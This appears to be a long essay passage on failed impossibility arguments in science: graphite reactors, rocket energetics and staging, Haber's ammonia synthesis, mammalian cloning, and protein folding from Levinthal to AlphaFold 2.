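Fermi's group built a series of experimental piles of graphite and uranium and measured *k* for each as if the pile were infinite. A pile in March 1942 reached 0.87, losing neutrons to impurities and to the iron cans that held the uranium oxide. Removing the cans raised *k* to 0.918 in the next pile. Purer graphite raised it to 0.995 in May, and purer oxide took it past 1 in the summer. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a pile with some 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide sustained a chain reaction for 28 minutes at a power of about half a watt. The plutonium reactors that followed at Hanford, in Washington State, had a power of 250 megawatts.

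### Bothe's graphite

German physicists were also trying to build a reactor, but they gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was very hard to get. In the traditional story, which Reed also gives, they gave up on graphite because of an experimental error by Walther Bothe in Heidelberg.

In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen put a neutron source inside a sphere of the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity and measured how far the neutrons spread before the material captured them. A shorter distance means a larger capture cross-section, which measures how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron. They got 9.2 millibarns (mb). Bothe then burned some of the graphite, found that the ash accounted for 1.7 mb, and assigned the other 7.5 mb to carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3 mb. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the project, had calculated that a reactor would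 not work above 7.8 mb, so even perfectly pure carbon seemed to leave almost no margin. Bothe concluded that carbon could "hardly be considered as a braking substance", even when made by the best known processes.

Boron caused the unexplained neutron capture. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as strongly as a carbon atom, so seven boron atoms in a million more than double the capture. Much of the boron escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so Bothe's ash didn't contain it. A few months later Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen measured the Siemens graphite and found about seven parts per million.

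It is disputed whether this mistake kept Germany from building a reactor. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* that it did not. Heisenberg said after the war that air between Bothe's blocks had spoiled the measurement. Park and colleagues simulated the experiment and found that one per cent of air would have pushed the result to 17.7 mb. They also corrected a value that Bothe had borrowed for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which brought his figure for the graphite down to about 7.7 mb. The impurities Hanle measured predict the same figure to within one per cent. Two independent measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely if Bothe had botched the experiment.

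The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but it still rejected graphite on the ground that it was "practically impossible to produce carbon with a higher degree of purity". American suppliers had been nearly as discouraging. Fermi burned a sample of American graphite in the same month as Bothe and found that the ash captured less than half as many neutrons as he expected. Szilard guessed that the boron had evaporated. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at a rival graphite maker, National Carbon, had measured the boron in that graphite for Szilard, and he dismissed the idea for much the same reason that Bothe had. The outcome changed because scientists from the American project came across a particularly clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

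So Bothe was right about the graphite he had but wrong about carbon in general. The army's version of the argument rests on a small-scale closure premise, that this graphite fails and nobody can make better. That premise was false in Pennsylvania, but Park and colleagues believe it was true in wartime Germany, which was short of oil and needed every ton of coke for steel, and they may well be right. This is harder to prove than the physics, because it depends on what the German war economy could have spared for a project with the highest priority, which the project did not have in 1942.

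### Bickerton's gram of nitroglycerine

Bickerton argued that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to leave the Earth for good, and that at this speed each gram carries energy equivalent to 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", contains fewer than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that even with nothing to carry, it has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, and that "the proposition appears to be basically impossible". Clarke reprinted the argument in *Profiles of the Future*, and Arsov (2025) reproduces the passage in *Quotes*.

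Bickerton's figures are right. Seven miles a second is 11.3 kilometres per second, and half its square comes to about 63,000 joules per gram, or roughly 15,000 calories. Clarke objected that nitroglycerine was a poor choice because kerosene and liquid oxygen contain more energy for their weight. This is true, but even hydrogen burned with oxygen gives well under 4,000 calories per gram, so every chemical fuel fails Bickerton's test.

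Bickerton showed that a gram of nitroglycerine has too little energy to escape the Earth, but his test is flawed because the fuel doesn't have to leave. It can burn near the ground and give its energy to a payload. On energy alone, ten grams of explosive could launch one gram of payload. The amount actually needed is higher, because the exhaust carries off part of the energy.

People continued to make the argument after it had been refuted. In 1935 a New Zealand newspaper column, *Random Notes*, cited experts who put the energy requirement at just over 15,000 calories and knew of no suitable propellant.

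### The rocket equation

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the correct calculation in 1903. A rocket of mass *m* throws a small mass d*m* of gas backwards at speed *u*. Momentum balances, so the rocket gains a speed d*v* = *u* d*m*/*m*. Adding up all these small gains while the mass falls from *m*₀ at launch to *m*₁ when the fuel is gone gives

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), or *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(Δ*v*/*u*)

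A rocket does not need air, because it pushes against its own exhaust. Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* recounts that an unsigned New York Times editorial of 1920 denied that a rocket could work in a vacuum.

A rocket must reach 11.2 kilometres per second (km/s) to escape Earth. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the mass ratio is e^(11.2/3), or about 42, so each ton that escapes needs 41 tons of fuel. Because the exhaust speed is in the exponent, a small increase in it greatly reduces the fuel needed. The American physicist Robert Goddard (1919) measured exhaust speeds of about 1,000 feet per second in ordinary powder rockets, which turned only 2 per cent of their heat into motion. With a better chamber and nozzle, he reached nearly 8,000 feet per second. Time magazine reported 3,000 to 4,000 feet per second for rockets between the wars.

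| Exhaust speed | Type of rocket | Mass ratio for escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km/s | Ordinary powder rocket | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1.2 km/s | Upper figure in Time | about 9,800 |
| 2.4 km/s | Goddard's improved chamber | about 100 |
| 3.0 km/s | Kerosene and oxygen, roughly | 42 |
| 4.5 km/s | Hydrogen and oxygen | 12 |

A sceptic who had used the first row would have had a much better argument than Bickerton's.

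A rocket must also carry tanks and engines. If these make up a tenth of its loaded mass, it can burn at most nine-tenths of that mass. With exhaust at 3 km/s, it then reaches at most 3 × ln 10 = 6.9 km/s, even with no payload. A single-stage rocket built to these figures cannot escape from the Earth.

Staging removes this limit by dropping empty tanks during the climb, so that the remaining fuel no longer has to accelerate them. If the same proportions hold for each stage and each adds the same speed, a two-stage rocket needs a launch mass of about 270 times its payload, and a three-stage rocket needs about 110 times. More stages lower the ratio further, but never below 42, the ratio for a rocket with tanks that weigh nothing. Gravity and air resistance increase all these ratios.

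The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in September 1959. According to Clarke, its payload weighed half a ton, and most of the several hundred tons of kerosene and oxygen that launched it never rose more than a few miles above Russia.

### Campbell's million tons

In a 1941 paper in the Philosophical Magazine, the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell used the rocket equation to estimate that carrying one pound to the Moon and back would take a launch mass of about a million tons, a ratio of some two billion to one. The Apollo missions launched roughly 600 pounds for every pound that came home, counting the whole returning capsule as payload.

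Clarke found no fault in Campbell's mathematics, only in his assumptions. Campbell had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket spent most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. Hovering near the ground for five minutes takes as much fuel as gaining 2.9 km/s in the absence of gravity. With exhaust at 3 km/s, those five minutes multiply the launch mass by 2.7, and twenty minutes multiply it by 50. A return journey raises the launch mass further, because the fuel for the way home is part of the payload on the way out. If each leg needs a ratio of launch mass to final mass of 42, the round trip needs 42², or nearly 1,800. Apollo reduced its launch mass by leaving part of the ship in orbit round the Moon and using the Earth's atmosphere as a brake.

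Goddard had addressed the choice of path two decades earlier, in a 1921 reply to his critics in Scientific American. He explained that he had chosen the speed at each height to minimize the starting mass, allowing for both air resistance and gravity. Campbell's million tons applied to one bad flight plan, but a reader could easily take it as the requirement for any trip to the Moon. Soon after the war, Time printed an estimate that sending a 100-ton spaceship out of the Earth's gravitational field on a one-way trip would take nearly 8,000 tons of propellant, or about 80 tons per ton of spaceship.

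### Where each argument broke

Rutherford's calculation of the limit on a route that people were proposing remains correct. His wider conclusion was wrong because of a process that nobody had yet discovered, so it belongs with what Clarke called failures of imagination. Bickerton's calculation applies to a lump of fuel that carries all of itself away from Earth, which no rocket designer had suggested. Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had both published the correct calculation before he wrote.

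Because of this difference, anyone with Goddard's paper could have refuted Bickerton in an afternoon, without building a rocket, but nobody could have refuted Rutherford in 1933. Szilard could describe the kind of element that would defeat Rutherford's argument, but he could not name one, and for the next five years the evidence would have favored a physicist who doubted him.

Richard Woolley, later Britain's Astronomer Royal, reviewed a book on rockets for Nature in 1936 and called its plans "essentially impracticable". The book compared rockets to aeroplanes, which experts had also once thought impossible, and Woolley replied that such an analogy "may be misleading". He was wrong about rockets but right about the analogy, because the Wrights' success had no bearing on how much fuel it takes to leave the Earth.

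## Arguments that held one condition fixed: ammonia and cloned mammals

In 1905 the German chemist Fritz Haber reported that when nitrogen and hydrogen passed over very hot iron, only about one molecule in eight thousand ended up as ammonia. In 1984 two biologists in Philadelphia, James McGrath and Davor Solter, reported that nuclei from mouse embryos of four or more cells did not start a new embryo when placed in an emptied egg. Neither report contains an error like the one in Bickerton's argument about nitroglycerine, but each experiment held one condition fixed: the pressure in Haber's case, and the kind of egg in McGrath and Solter's. Haber raised the pressure himself, and by 1909 his apparatus was producing liquid ammonia. Another biologist used a different kind of egg and had cloned lambs within two years.

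### Why chemists wanted ammonia

Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but plants cannot use it in that form because a strong triple bond holds the atoms together in pairs. Plants and makers of explosives both need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen combined with another element, as in ammonia (NH₃) or nitrates. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat-eaters would run short of bread within decades unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) puts the supply in 1900 at 230,000 tons of nitrogen from nitrate deposits, mainly in Chile, and 85,000 tons from plants that turned coal into coke. A naval blockade could cut a country like Germany off from the nitrate deposits.

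Two other processes for fixing nitrogen from the air reached industry before Haber's. In Norway, Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde blew air through an electric arc at 2,000 to 3,000 °C, where nitrogen and oxygen combine, and cooled the product before it could decompose. In Germany, Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro heated calcium carbide in nitrogen to make calcium cyanamide, which works as a fertiliser and gives off ammonia when treated with steam. Both processes used so much electricity that they were most profitable near cheap hydropower. Together they supplied about 5 per cent of the world's fixed nitrogen in 1913.

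### Heat, pressure and yield

The direct route looks simpler:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that ammonia forms and breaks down at the same time. When the two processes run equally fast, the mixture is at equilibrium and its composition stops changing.

At room temperature the equilibrium mixture would be nearly all ammonia, but nitrogen's triple bond is so hard to break that nothing happens. Heating gives more molecules the energy to react, but because forming ammonia gives out heat, it also shifts the equilibrium back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. Ekstrand (1920), in *Award ceremony speech*, attributed earlier failures to these two problems when he presented Haber's Nobel Prize. A catalyst speeds up the reaction in both directions equally, so it cannot improve the equilibrium at a given temperature and can only let the chemist work at a lower one.

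Pressure helps because four molecules of gas turn into two, which take up half the space. Its effect follows from the equilibrium constant

*K* = *p*(NH₃) / [*p*(N₂)^½ *p*(H₂)^(3/2)]

where each *p* is the share of the pressure, in atmospheres, due to one gas. *K* depends only on the temperature. Let *x* be the fraction of the mixture that is ammonia and *P* the total pressure. If the rest is one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen, then *p*(N₂) is *P*(1 − *x*)/4 and *p*(H₂) is three times that, and the equation becomes

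*x* / (1 − *x*)² = 0.325 *K P*

Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol fitted their 1908 measurements of the ammonia equilibrium with log₁₀ *K* = 2,800/*T* − 6.06, where *K* is the equilibrium constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 500 °C, *K* is 0.0036. A mixture of one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen would then yield 0.12 per cent ammonia at equilibrium at 1 atmosphere, and 16.5 per cent at 200 atmospheres. A longer formula in their paper gives 18 per cent at the higher pressure.

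| Temperature | Ammonia at 1 atmosphere | Ammonia at 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | 2.1% | 62% |
| 400 °C | 0.41% | 35% |
| 500 °C | 0.12% | 17% |
| 600 °C | 0.046% | 7.8% |
| 700 °C | 0.021% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 °C | 0.0045% | 0.9% |

Haber and Le Rossignol had measured only between about 700 and 1,000 °C, so the upper rows are extrapolations. They show why Haber needed both high pressure and a catalyst that worked below red heat. At 1,000 °C, high pressure alone still gives less than 1 per cent ammonia.

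### From Ostwald's iron to the plant at Oppau

Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, thought in 1900 that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. His patent application described nearly all of the process that later worked: a metal catalyst, high pressure, and a loop that removed the ammonia and recirculated the remaining gas. He offered it to the chemical company BASF, where a young chemist named Carl Bosch tested it. Bosch heated two iron wires, then passed nitrogen and hydrogen over one and pure hydrogen over the other. The pure hydrogen should have produced no ammonia, but it gave 6.2 milligrams, while the mixture gave only 3.6. The iron had contained nitrogen from its manufacture, and Ostwald withdrew the application because his ammonia had come from that nitrogen.

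The French chemist Henry Le Chatelier tried pressures of up to 100 atmospheres in 1901. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, he gave up after a large explosion.

When an Austrian firm asked Haber in 1903 whether it should make ammonia from the elements, he pointed out how cheaply coking plants already produced it and tried to pass the job to Ostwald. He eventually took it on with Gabriel van Oordt. Nobody then knew even the order of magnitude of the fraction of ammonia present at equilibrium. The two men ran ammonia through a hot pipe with an iron catalyst, where nearly all of it broke up. They removed the remaining ammonia and ran the resulting nitrogen and hydrogen through a second pipe at the same temperature, where a little ammonia formed again. If both pipes ended with the same fraction of ammonia, the gas had reached equilibrium and was not just picking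 up nitrogen from the iron. They settled on 0.012 per cent at 1,020 °C and ordinary pressure.

Walther Nernst, a more famous chemist in Berlin, thought the figure of 0.012 per cent too high. He had just found a way to calculate equilibria from heat measurements, using what is now called the third law of thermodynamics, and he calculated that this yield would occur at a temperature 400 degrees lower. He wrote to Haber in the autumn of 1906, and the two debated the discrepancy before the Bunsen Society in Hamburg in May 1907. By then Haber had repeated his experiments and lowered his figure to 0.0048 per cent at 1,000 °C. Nernst had worked at 50 to 70 atmospheres and got 0.0032 per cent after converting his results to ordinary pressure. He told the meeting that manufacture might have been worth considering at Haber's earlier yields, but that the true yields were about a third as large.

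Haber objected that Nernst had only measured ammonia as it formed and had never approached the equilibrium by starting with ammonia and letting it decompose. With a weak catalyst, the reaction might have stopped before reaching equilibrium. Haber seems to have been right. The Catalysis Society of Japan (2023) notes that Nernst's theory agreed with Haber's measurements once accurate values for the heat capacity of ammonia were available.

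Histories often present this meeting as the moment Nernst taught Haber to use pressure. Johnson rejects this because Haber had discussed pressure in print in 1905. He also points out that Nernst had signed a contract with another chemical company in September 1906 to develop ammonia synthesis, so Nernst's gloomy remarks in Hamburg are poor evidence of what he believed.

Le Rossignol built an apparatus for 30 atmospheres, making the valves himself. At 700 °C the yield was 0.65 per cent, thirty times the yield at ordinary pressure, as the equation predicts. Extrapolating to 600 °C and 200 atmospheres gave about 8 per cent. Manufacturers of liquid air were already working at 200 atmospheres, which suggested that a chemical plant could too.

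A yield of 8 per cent is enough if the unreacted gas is recycled, because equilibrium limits only the conversion in each pass. Ammonia liquefies on cooling long before nitrogen or hydrogen does, so it is easy to remove. With 8 per cent ammonia in the outgoing gas, each pass converts about 15 per cent of the nitrogen and hydrogen, and ten passes at constant pressure convert 80 per cent.

On 2 July 1909 Haber and Le Rossignol demonstrated the loop to visitors from BASF. A faulty bolt delayed the demonstration so long that Bosch went home, but his colleague Alwin Mittasch stayed and saw the ammonia drip out. Haber and Le Rossignol had used uranium and osmium as catalysts. Their American patent, reprinted by Today in Science History, gives an example with osmium at 175 atmospheres and 550 °C. The yield was 8 per cent, roughly four-fifths of what equilibrium allows under those conditions.

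Osmium is so rare that one firm's stock, which BASF considered buying, was nearly the whole world's supply. By January 1910 Mittasch had an iron-based mixture that worked about as well as osmium. Hot hydrogen under pressure makes steel brittle, so Bosch lined the steel reaction tubes with soft iron. Bosch (1932) made the apparatus the subject of his own Nobel lecture. The first plant opened at Oppau in late 1913, and by 1918 the process supplied about 40 per cent of Germany's fixed nitrogen.

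### Whether anyone called it impossible

Two sentences in Haber's 1905 paper come closest to an impossibility argument. The first is that from red heat upwards "no catalyst can produce more than traces of ammonia" at normal pressure. This covers every catalyst, even those nobody had yet tried, and it is still true because no catalyst moves an equilibrium. The second is "Even with much increased pressure, the equilibrium position remains unfavorable". Haber experimented at ordinary pressure, for what he called practical reasons, but he also considered high pressure and judged it unfavorable. The popular account that he gave up because he had only thought about ordinary pressure is therefore wrong.

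The judgement is odd given his own figures. His 1905 table, which overstated the yields, lists 0.21 per cent ammonia at 627 °C and 1 atmosphere. By the equation above, that would rise to 24 per cent at 200 atmospheres, though the true figure is nearer 6. So the equilibrium can't have been the whole obstacle. A more likely one is that nobody had run a reactor at such a pressure and close to red heat. The Catalysis Society of Japan reports that even after BASF had patented the loop in October 1908, it seemed hard to believe that any steel could survive those conditions.

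"Unfavourable" is also much weaker than "impossible". Haber repeated both sentences in an April 1908 paper and called them undisputedly correct, although he had signed a contract with BASF the month before to develop the process. The two were consistent because a good loop that recirculates unreacted gas can work with an equilibrium as poor as 8 per cent. His 1905 textbook made the more sweeping claim that the inertness of nitrogen would "always" cause economic difficulties for such a process, but this was a forecast about costs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Synthesis of Ammonia from Its Elements*, Haber (1920) said he had expected his laboratory work only to confirm basic principles.

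Stronger wording appears only second-hand. The Catalysis Society writes that Haber thought the synthesis practically impossible until his results at high pressure began to change his mind. In 1910 BASF wanted him to tell the public that a process until then "assumed hopeless" had succeeded, but the company had patents pending and so had reason to describe it that way. Many people, including Haber, doubted that anyone could make ammonia this way at a profit. Haber measured the equilibrium limit and worked out how to make ammonia despite it, but nobody in this history had argued from that limit that the goal was impossible, so he had no impossibility argument to overturn.

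### McGrath and Solter's mice

McGrath and Solter did use the word "impossible". They worked on nuclear transfer, in which a biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of another cell. If the egg develops, the animal has the donor's nuclear genes and is its clone. This had partly succeeded in frogs. According to *25th Anniversary of Cloning by Somatic-Cell Nuclear Transfer*, about 1 per cent of transfers from the gut cells of tadpoles had produced normal adult frogs, but nobody had raised an adult frog from an adult cell.

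There was one report of success in mammals. In 1981, Karl Illmensee and Peter Hoppe announced that they had obtained three mice from cells of the inner cell mass, the clump inside an early embryo that becomes the body. According to First and Prather, neither McGrath and Solter nor others could repeat the result.

McGrath and Solter's failure carried weight because their technique was better. Illmensee and Hoppe had injected nuclei through the egg's membrane with a needle, whereas McGrath and Solter removed the old nuclei by microsurgery and used a virus to fuse the new one with the egg. They had described the method a year earlier in *Nuclear transplantation in the mouse embryo by microsurgery and cell fusion* (1983). Over 90 per cent of the embryos survived, and they developed to term about as often as untouched embryos.

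McGrath and Solter (1984), in *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, then tried nuclei from older and older donors. They always transferred them into a zygote, a fertilised egg that has not yet divided, after removing its own nuclei.

| Source of the nucleus | Result |
|---|---|
| Another one-cell embryo | More than 90% reached the blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells ready to implant |
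| Two-cell embryo | Some reached the blastocyst or the stage before it |
| Four-cell embryo | None did |
| Eight-cell embryo | None did |
| Inner cell mass | None did |

McGrath and Solter ruled out the scraps of membrane and cell fluid that came across with the nucleus as the cause of the failed nuclear transfers. They attributed the failures to the nucleus rapidly losing its totipotency, the ability to direct the development of a whole animal. They concluded that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible".

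That conclusion goes beyond the results. They had tested only mice but wrote about mammals, and had tested only fertilised eggs but wrote about nuclear transfer. The word "simple" qualifies the claim, though it is hard to know how much they meant it to exclude.

### A different egg, then a different donor cell

In 1986 Steen Willadsen, a Danish vet working in Cambridge, reported transferring nuclei from sheep embryos into unfertilised eggs. Nuclei from eight-cell embryos produced live lambs, although the mouse nuclei from that stage had failed completely.

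An unfertilised egg is paused in the middle of a cell division until fertilisation. Its fluid contains proteins that dissolve the membrane round any nucleus placed in it and pack the chromosomes tightly. This exposes the donor's DNA directly to the egg's proteins, which can reset the pattern of active and inactive genes. In a zygote, this phase has ended and many of the proteins have moved into the new nuclei. When McGrath and Solter removed those nuclei, they probably also removed much of what the donor nucleus needed.

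The choice of recipient cell mattered more than the choice of species. Emptied zygotes were also poor recipients in other mammals, and in 1987 Yukio Tsunoda and colleagues produced live mice by putting nuclei from four-cell and eight-cell embryos into emptied two-cell embryos. Still, *40 years of AETE*, a history of reproductive technology in Europe, notes that mice turned out to be harder to clone than livestock. One likely reason is that a mouse embryo switches on its own genes at the two-cell stage, which leaves a transferred nucleus very little time to adjust.

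Willadsen's method copied embryos. Cattle breeders lost interest in it because each embryo supplied at most 20 or 30 nuclei and nobody could predict what sort of animal it would have become. Copying an adult required getting a specialised cell to restart development.

The group that managed it, at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, wanted to alter the genes of sheep. The usual method in mice relied on embryonic stem cells, which are hard to obtain from sheep, and the history *Between mice and sheep* traces how this led Ian Wilmut's team to nuclear transfer. Keith Campbell, a specialist in the cell cycle, saw that it mattered when the donor nucleus was taken. A cell copies its DNA once before each division, but the egg makes a transferred nucleus copy its DNA even if it has already done so, so a nucleus taken after copying ends up with twice the right amount. Campbell starved the donor cells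 of nutrients until they stopped growing and rested before copying their DNA. In 1996 he, Wilmut and colleagues reported lambs cloned from embryo cells they had grown in the laboratory. Two of the lambs, Megan and Morag, survived in good health.

The same method produced Dolly, using cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe. Wilmut, Campbell and colleagues reported in 1997 that they had fused 277 such cells with emptied eggs. Of these, 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and one became a lamb (0.4 per cent of the fused eggs, or 3.4 per cent of the embryos). Campbell thought the resting state also made the nucleus easier to reset, but other researchers cloned calves from dividing cells in 1998, so starving the cells isn't strictly necessary.

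In the same year, Teruhiko Wakayama and colleagues in Hawaii cloned mice by injecting nuclei from the cells that surround the egg in the ovary into emptied, unfertilised eggs. In their first experiments, between 2 and 3 per cent of the transferred embryos developed to term. Nature published the result with a commentary by Davor Solter in the same issue.

### One route or two

McGrath and Solter said that cloning mammals was impossible, but others later did it, so their argument failed in the ordinary sense. Which of its premises was false depends on how finely one distinguishes between routes to cloning.

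| What counts as the route | Was the route limit correct? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a nucleus into any emptied egg | No | The route worked |
| Putting a nucleus into an emptied zygote | Yes, as they did it | Another route existed |
| Their exact procedure, if that is what "simple" meant | Yes | Nothing, since they had ruled out only a method |

On the first reading, this is an ordinary scientific error. On the second, it is a clear example of a sound limit combined with a false closure premise. On the third, it is not a claim about the goal, so it does not count as a failed impossibility argument.

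One can always divide a route more finely. In 2007 Dieter Egli, Kevin Eggan and colleagues showed that even zygotes can be used to clone mice, if the experimenter halts them mid-division and replaces their chromosomes then. The route that McGrath and Solter closed therefore narrows again, to the use of zygotes between divisions. Someone who keeps adding conditions in this way can count almost any careful negative result as true, and then blame every failed prediction on closure.

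One way to tell whether a change creates a new route is to check whether the author's reason still applies after it. Rutherford dismissed atomic power because charged particles lose their energy on the way to a nucleus. That doesn't apply to neutrons in a chain reaction, so Szilard had found a new route. Haber's equation already includes pressure, so raising it from 1 to 200 atmospheres only changes a number in the same calculation. The high-pressure process is the same route at a different setting, much as Atlas was an ordinary pedalled helicopter with bigger rotors.

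McGrath and Solter reasoned that the nucleus had lost its totipotency. If that had been true, changing the egg would not have helped, but it did. Their data showed only that a certain nucleus and a certain egg do not work together, and they put the whole fault on the nucleus. By this test their argument counts as overturned, but it failed because they misread their own limit, so it is not a clean example of a correct limit with a false closure premise.

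The test's weakness is that it depends on what authors choose to write. If McGrath and Solter had printed the same table and conclusion without an explanation, the only limit to examine would have been the one they observed. That limit was correct for the eggs they used, so the case would move to the other column. Whoever sorts the cases should at least use the original text to decide which route an argument covered before looking at the outcome, because afterwards a defender can call any success a different method, and a critic can call it the same one.

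## Arguments from the size of the search: protein folding and Go

Some problems look hopeless because they have too many possible answers. A protein of 150 amino acids could fold into something like 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and the board game Go could be played in about 10³⁶⁰ ways. If every atom in the observable universe had checked a trillion candidates a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked only about 10¹¹⁰ by now. Even with faster computers, nobody will ever find the right shape or the best move by trying every possibility.

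To conclude that so large a search is impossible, the argument needs the closure premise that a solver has to check the possibilities one by one. This is often false. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, yet anyone can sort one in a few minutes, because each card put in its place rules out an enormous number of orders at once. Difficulty therefore depends less on the number of candidates than on whether the problem has structure that lets a solver discard most of them without checking them.

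### Levinthal's estimate

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biochemists call residues once they are linked. Most chains must fold into one particular shape to function. *Early Days of Studying the Mechanism of Protein Folding* (2005) recounts how the biochemist Christian Anfinsen came to see folding as part of the problem of the genetic code. A gene determines the order of the residues, and that order must somehow determine the shape. Many proteins unfolded in a test tube return to their original shape on their own once suitable conditions are restored.

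*How to Fold Graciously* (1969), a listener's notes on a talk by the American molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, contains the famous estimate of how many shapes such a chain could try. Levinthal considered a chain of 150 residues with 450 adjustable angles, 300 of them rotations along the backbone. He estimated that it had 10³⁰⁰ configurations, even with each angle known only to about 6 degrees.

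The notes don't show how Levinthal arrived at 10³⁰⁰ configurations. Ten settings for each of the 300 rotations would give exactly that number, while steps of a tenth of a radian would give 63 settings each and about 10⁵⁴⁰ configurations. Many retellings replace his chain with one of 100 residues, for which a typical count is 10⁷⁰ shapes. The argument holds for all of these counts, because even the smallest search would last more than 10⁵¹ years at a hundred-billionth of a second per shape. Real proteins fold in seconds or less, and Levinthal estimated that a chain could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time.

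Levinthal argued that proteins could not fold if random search were their only route. Since they fold in every living cell, he concluded that they must use another. He thought that neighbouring stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest of the folding.

Guidance can greatly shorten the search. If each of the 300 rotations could settle into its correct setting independently of the others, ten tries apiece would be enough, or 3,000 in all. Residues in a real protein affect each other, so this estimate is far too low. But in 1992 the chemist Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated that a modest energy advantage for correct local arrangements would cut the folding time from longer than the age of the universe to about a second.

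Levinthal had some experimental evidence that the route matters. His mutant bacteria could make a certain enzyme only below 37 °C, but once formed, the enzyme survived heating to 90 °C. If a protein always settled into its most stable state, a structure that is stable at 90 °C should also have formed at 40 °C. The evidence is indirect because, as he pointed out, the slowest step in making this enzyme was joining two finished chains.

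Levinthal also did not think that prediction was hopeless, because he was trying to do it. His abstract *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* (1968) describes a computer display on which a researcher could push and pull a model protein while a program lowered its energy. He used it to obtain a plausible structure for the protein cytochrome c, though he had not established that the folding process he proposed was the only one possible.

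### What the hardness proofs cover

Mathematicians later made the search argument more rigorous, using a model that the biophysicist Ken Dill had proposed in the 1980s. In the model, each residue is a bead that either repels water (H) or attracts it (P), and the chain runs along the lines of a grid without crossing itself. Each pair of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not along the chain lowers the energy by one unit. Solving the model means finding the fold with the most such pairs.

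In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that this problem is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional one. If a problem is NP-hard, a fast method for solving all its cases would give a fast method for every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the chain's length. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

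These proofs don't assume that a solver checks shapes one at a time. If the common belief is right, they cover every algorithm, so a cleverer one won't get round them. But they concern methods that find the best fold for every possible sequence, while biologists want good predictions for the sequences that occur in nature.

Natural proteins are unlikely to be the hard cases. Berger and Leighton proved their theorem by constructing artificial chains whose best fold encodes the solution to a packing puzzle. A protein that took years to fold would be useless to an organism, so natural selection has favoured sequences that fold quickly. Natural proteins already fold quickly in cells, which is good evidence that their folds are easier to find than those in the worst case.

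A prediction can be useful without being perfect, and the lowest-energy fold may not be the right target. Levinthal suspected that a protein might settle in any energy minimum deep enough to hold it. If that minimum did turn out to be the deepest, he thought the reason would be evolution rather than physical chemistry.

### How AlphaFold 2 avoids the search

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds. It first searches databases for related sequences, usually versions of the same protein in other species, and lines them up so that corresponding residues share a column.

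The columns carry information about the protein's shape. Suppose residues 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one larger may spoil the fit unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. If two columns vary together across many species, their residues are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

A neural network turns these hints into a table with one entry for every pair of residues, then revises the table repeatedly. It checks the pairs against each other in threes, since the distances between residues A, B and C must form a possible triangle. For Levinthal's chain of 150 residues, the table has a manageable 22,500 entries. A second part of the network converts the table into positions in space. The program then feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

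DeepMind trained the network on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. The network can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template, though it often does well without one. So AlphaFold 2 relies on evidence from evolution and from solved structures, which a count of possible shapes leaves out. The evolutionary evidence is hard to replace. John Jumper, who led the work, and his colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when the program had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

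In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 by averaging the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) of their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest targets, those without a useful template. Its typical error along the backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with nearly 3 for the next best team.

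### The final shape and the route to it

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, but not which parts form first or how long folding takes, so it leaves the question in Levinthal's title unanswered.

Researchers can watch small proteins fold by simulating the forces on every atom. In 2011 a group at D. E. Shaw Research reported folding 12 proteins this way, none longer than 80 residues, on a computer built for the purpose. The simulation calculates where each atom moves next, about 400 billion times for each millisecond of folding, without enumerating the possible shapes. Most proteins are larger and fold more slowly, so simulating them this way takes a great deal of computing time.

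AlphaFold also has trouble with proteins that have more than one working shape, as many do. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two distinct folds. It predicted both folds for only one of the seven such proteins outside its training data, even after the team generated about 280,000 predicted structures.

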